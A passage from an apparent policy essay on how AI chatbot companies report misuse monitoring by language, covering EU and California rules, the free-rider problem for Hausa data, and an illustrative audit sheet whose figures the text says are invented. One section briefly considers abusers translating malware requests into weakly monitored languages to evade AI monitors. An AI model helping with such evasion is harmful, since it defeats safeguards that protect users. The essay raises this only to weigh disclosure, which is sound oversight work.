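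The public also sees the results late. Companies do not have to publish their risk and audit reports until the second year in which the duties apply to them, according to the European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports*. For ChatGPT, that probably means 2028.

Researchers approved, or "vetted", by national regulators can request internal data about risks in the EU. Other researchers can request data that is already public on the service, under Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, as published by the Council of the European Union. Public data is useful for studying posts but not much use for studying a chatbot, because its conversations are private. A vetted researcher could plausibly ask OpenAI for flag and appeal rates in Latvian. The same request for Hausa would be harder to justify, because the research has to concern risks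 within the EU.

The European Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta gave researchers inadequate access even to public data, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

Meta's Oversight Board can examine a disputed post closely, with advice from people who know the language, and recommend changes to Meta's systems. But it chooses a small number of important cases from a huge number of appeals, so no one can tell from its decisions how often Meta makes mistakes in a language. It also has no power over OpenAI or Anthropic.

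### Rules for AI developers, and what they publish by choice

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a report that includes the languages the model supports. As with guard models, a list of supported languages doesn't show how well anything works in them, and the law doesn't require the developer to report how well it detects misuse in each.

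The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Its safety chapter covers severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. It has no equivalent of the DSA's tables of moderators and accuracy by language, so a company can follow the code without revealing whether it can detect ordinary fraud in Hungarian or Hausa.

Some companies publish more than the law requires. Anthropic (2026) summarises its safety tests on its Transparency Hub. In a test about elections, Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests, and it responded appropriately throughout 99% of longer conversations through the API and 98% on the Claude.ai website. The summaries for Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 report API and website results separately but give no results by language. They also mostly describe how the models behave, not whether Anthropic's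 monitors notice abuse.

Anthropic's enforcement figures for late 2024 are also totals, with no breakdown by language. OpenAI's threat reports name the languages that operators used, but only for the operations OpenAI chose to describe. Either company could split its ban and appeal counts by language with little effort, since both can identify languages automatically, and doing so would reveal far less about their methods than a threat report does.

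### Why companies underinvest

*Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023) describes the shortage of language data as a free-rider problem. Developers train language models largely on text from the web, which anyone can copy. If one company pays for better Hausa text and puts it online, its competitors benefit just as much.

Suppose a good Hausa dataset costs $500,000 and would be worth $200,000 to each of five companies. Its total value to them would be $1 million, but any company that paid for it alone would lose $300,000. If they split the cost, each would pay $100,000 and come out ahead. But each would do even better if the other four paid, so the dataset may never be built.

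Universities don't fill the gap, because researchers get more attention for work on English. Nicholas and Bhatia looked at the abstracts of 5,290 papers from the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body in the field. Of these, 311 mentioned English and 27 mentioned German, the next most common language. Another 4,720 mentioned no language, which almost always means the work was on English.

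The free-rider argument explains the lack of shared data better than it explains the lack of reviewers. A company that hires two Hausa reviewers keeps the whole benefit, because they review only its own conversations and it can keep the labelled data private. If it still doesn't hire them, the more likely reason is that Hausa speakers bring in little revenue. Nicholas and Bhatia similarly note that a language can have hundreds of millions of speakers and still not be worth the expense to a company.

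The two problems need different remedies. For shared data, Nicholas and Bhatia recommend public and charitable funding. They criticise an earlier American programme, LORELEI, which spent $26 million on language technology between 2015 and 2020. It produced many useful datasets, but the money went to large American universities and defence contractors, and the aim was software that could adapt quickly to any language, whereas moderation needs deeper knowledge of each one.

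They would rather fund local groups such as Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages. They also suggest competitions like EVALITA, in which researchers contribute Italian datasets and compete to build the best systems for them. Google has used some of that data to evaluate and improve its Italian moderation. A Hausa version could produce a good public test set cheaply, though companies would still need private test items that abusers and model developers have never seen.

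Disclosure might lead companies to hire more fluent reviewers, which public funding won't do. If every chatbot developer had to publish its number of fluent reviewers for each widely used language, a bank in Kano could compare those numbers when choosing a chatbot, so a developer could gain customers by hiring more reviewers. Journalists could also ask about the numbers before a crisis. People in Myanmar had no such figures to ask about before the crisis there.

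### Would publishing the gaps help abusers?

A company could reasonably object that publishing a table of recall by language would help criminals. If the table shows 90% in English and 20% in Hausa, someone who wants help with malware will translate the request into Hausa.

A published table of monitoring recall by language would most help outsiders who use a language as cover, since they can choose whichever language has the weakest monitoring. A fraudster who targets Hausa speakers has to write in Hausa anyway. Outsiders can already see at once whether a model refuses, and researchers have been publishing refusal gaps since 2023. Finding out whether monitoring detected the misuse is slower, because they have to wait to see whether the company bans the account. An exact recall figure would save them that work, especially if it were recent and split by type of abuse.

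This is a good reason to keep some numbers confidential, but not all of them. Knowing that a company has two Hausa reviewers, or that it overturns a quarter of Hausa bans on appeal, is very useful to someone who has lost an account and of little use in planning a scam.

A confidential audit could cover details that companies cannot safely publish. The EU's Digital Services Act already allows something similar for risk and audit reports. A company can remove information from the public version if it would create "significant vulnerabilities for the security of its service", but it must give regulators the complete report and explain what it removed. The Act has no such exemption for accuracy figures by language, so lawmakers evidently thought platforms could publish those safely.

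The company usually pays for a confidential audit, and an auditor without Hausa readers would have to trust the company's labels. A European regulator also has little reason to press for better monitoring in Hausa. Companies therefore need to publish some figures even when a full audit takes place.

### An audit sheet for one language

The following sheet would let an auditor judge the monitoring of one language for one month. The figures are invented, and the recall estimate is the one from the previous section, based on a random sample of unflagged conversations.

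| Item | Hausa, one month | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 200,000 conversations identified as Hausa | Rounded total |
| Missed by language identification | 40 of 500 conversations labelled English, from accounts that also write Hausa | Nothing |
| Flags | 400 | Half-yearly total |
| Readers available | 2 fluent readers, one from Nigeria and one from Niger; 45 hours in all | Number of readers and dialects covered |
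| False positives | 100 of 400 flags (25%) | Percentage |
| Estimated recall | 43%, with a 95% range of 23% to 73% | Whether the company measured it, and whether the whole range is above 50% |
| Accounts banned | 60 | Half-yearly total |
| Appeals overturned | 3 of 12 (25%) | Percentage |
| Wrongful bans without an appeal | 10 of 48 | Percentage |

The 45 hours allow one minute for each of the 400 flagged and 2,000 sampled conversations, plus a second reading of the 304 that the first reader marked as harmful.

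The public version would state that the company measured recall in Hausa but could not show it was above 50%. Many languages would probably have the same entry, so an abuser would learn little about which was weakest. The auditor would see the full range and could ask for a larger sample.

Appeals alone would undercount wrongful bans. Only 12 of the 60 banned users appealed, and 3 of them won. When the readers checked the other 48 bans, they found 10 more mistakes, so the company had wrongly banned 13 of the 60 users (22%). The people who didn't appeal may not have understood the English form or may have assumed that nobody would read a complaint in Hausa.

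A low rate of overturned appeals can mean that a company makes few mistakes or that it fails to correct them. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission, while about 4% of appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded in late 2024. Anthropic's lower rate could have either cause, and the two figures also cover different kinds of decisions. Having fluent readers recheck a sample of rejected appeals would help to tell these explanations apart.

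The auditor should draw the random sample and hire at least some of the readers, so that the company can't choose easy conversations or evaluate its own monitoring. A matching sheet for English would show whether a problem is specific to Hausa. If the company has no Hausa readers, it should enter "not measured" for recall and false positives instead of leaving Hausa out of the report.
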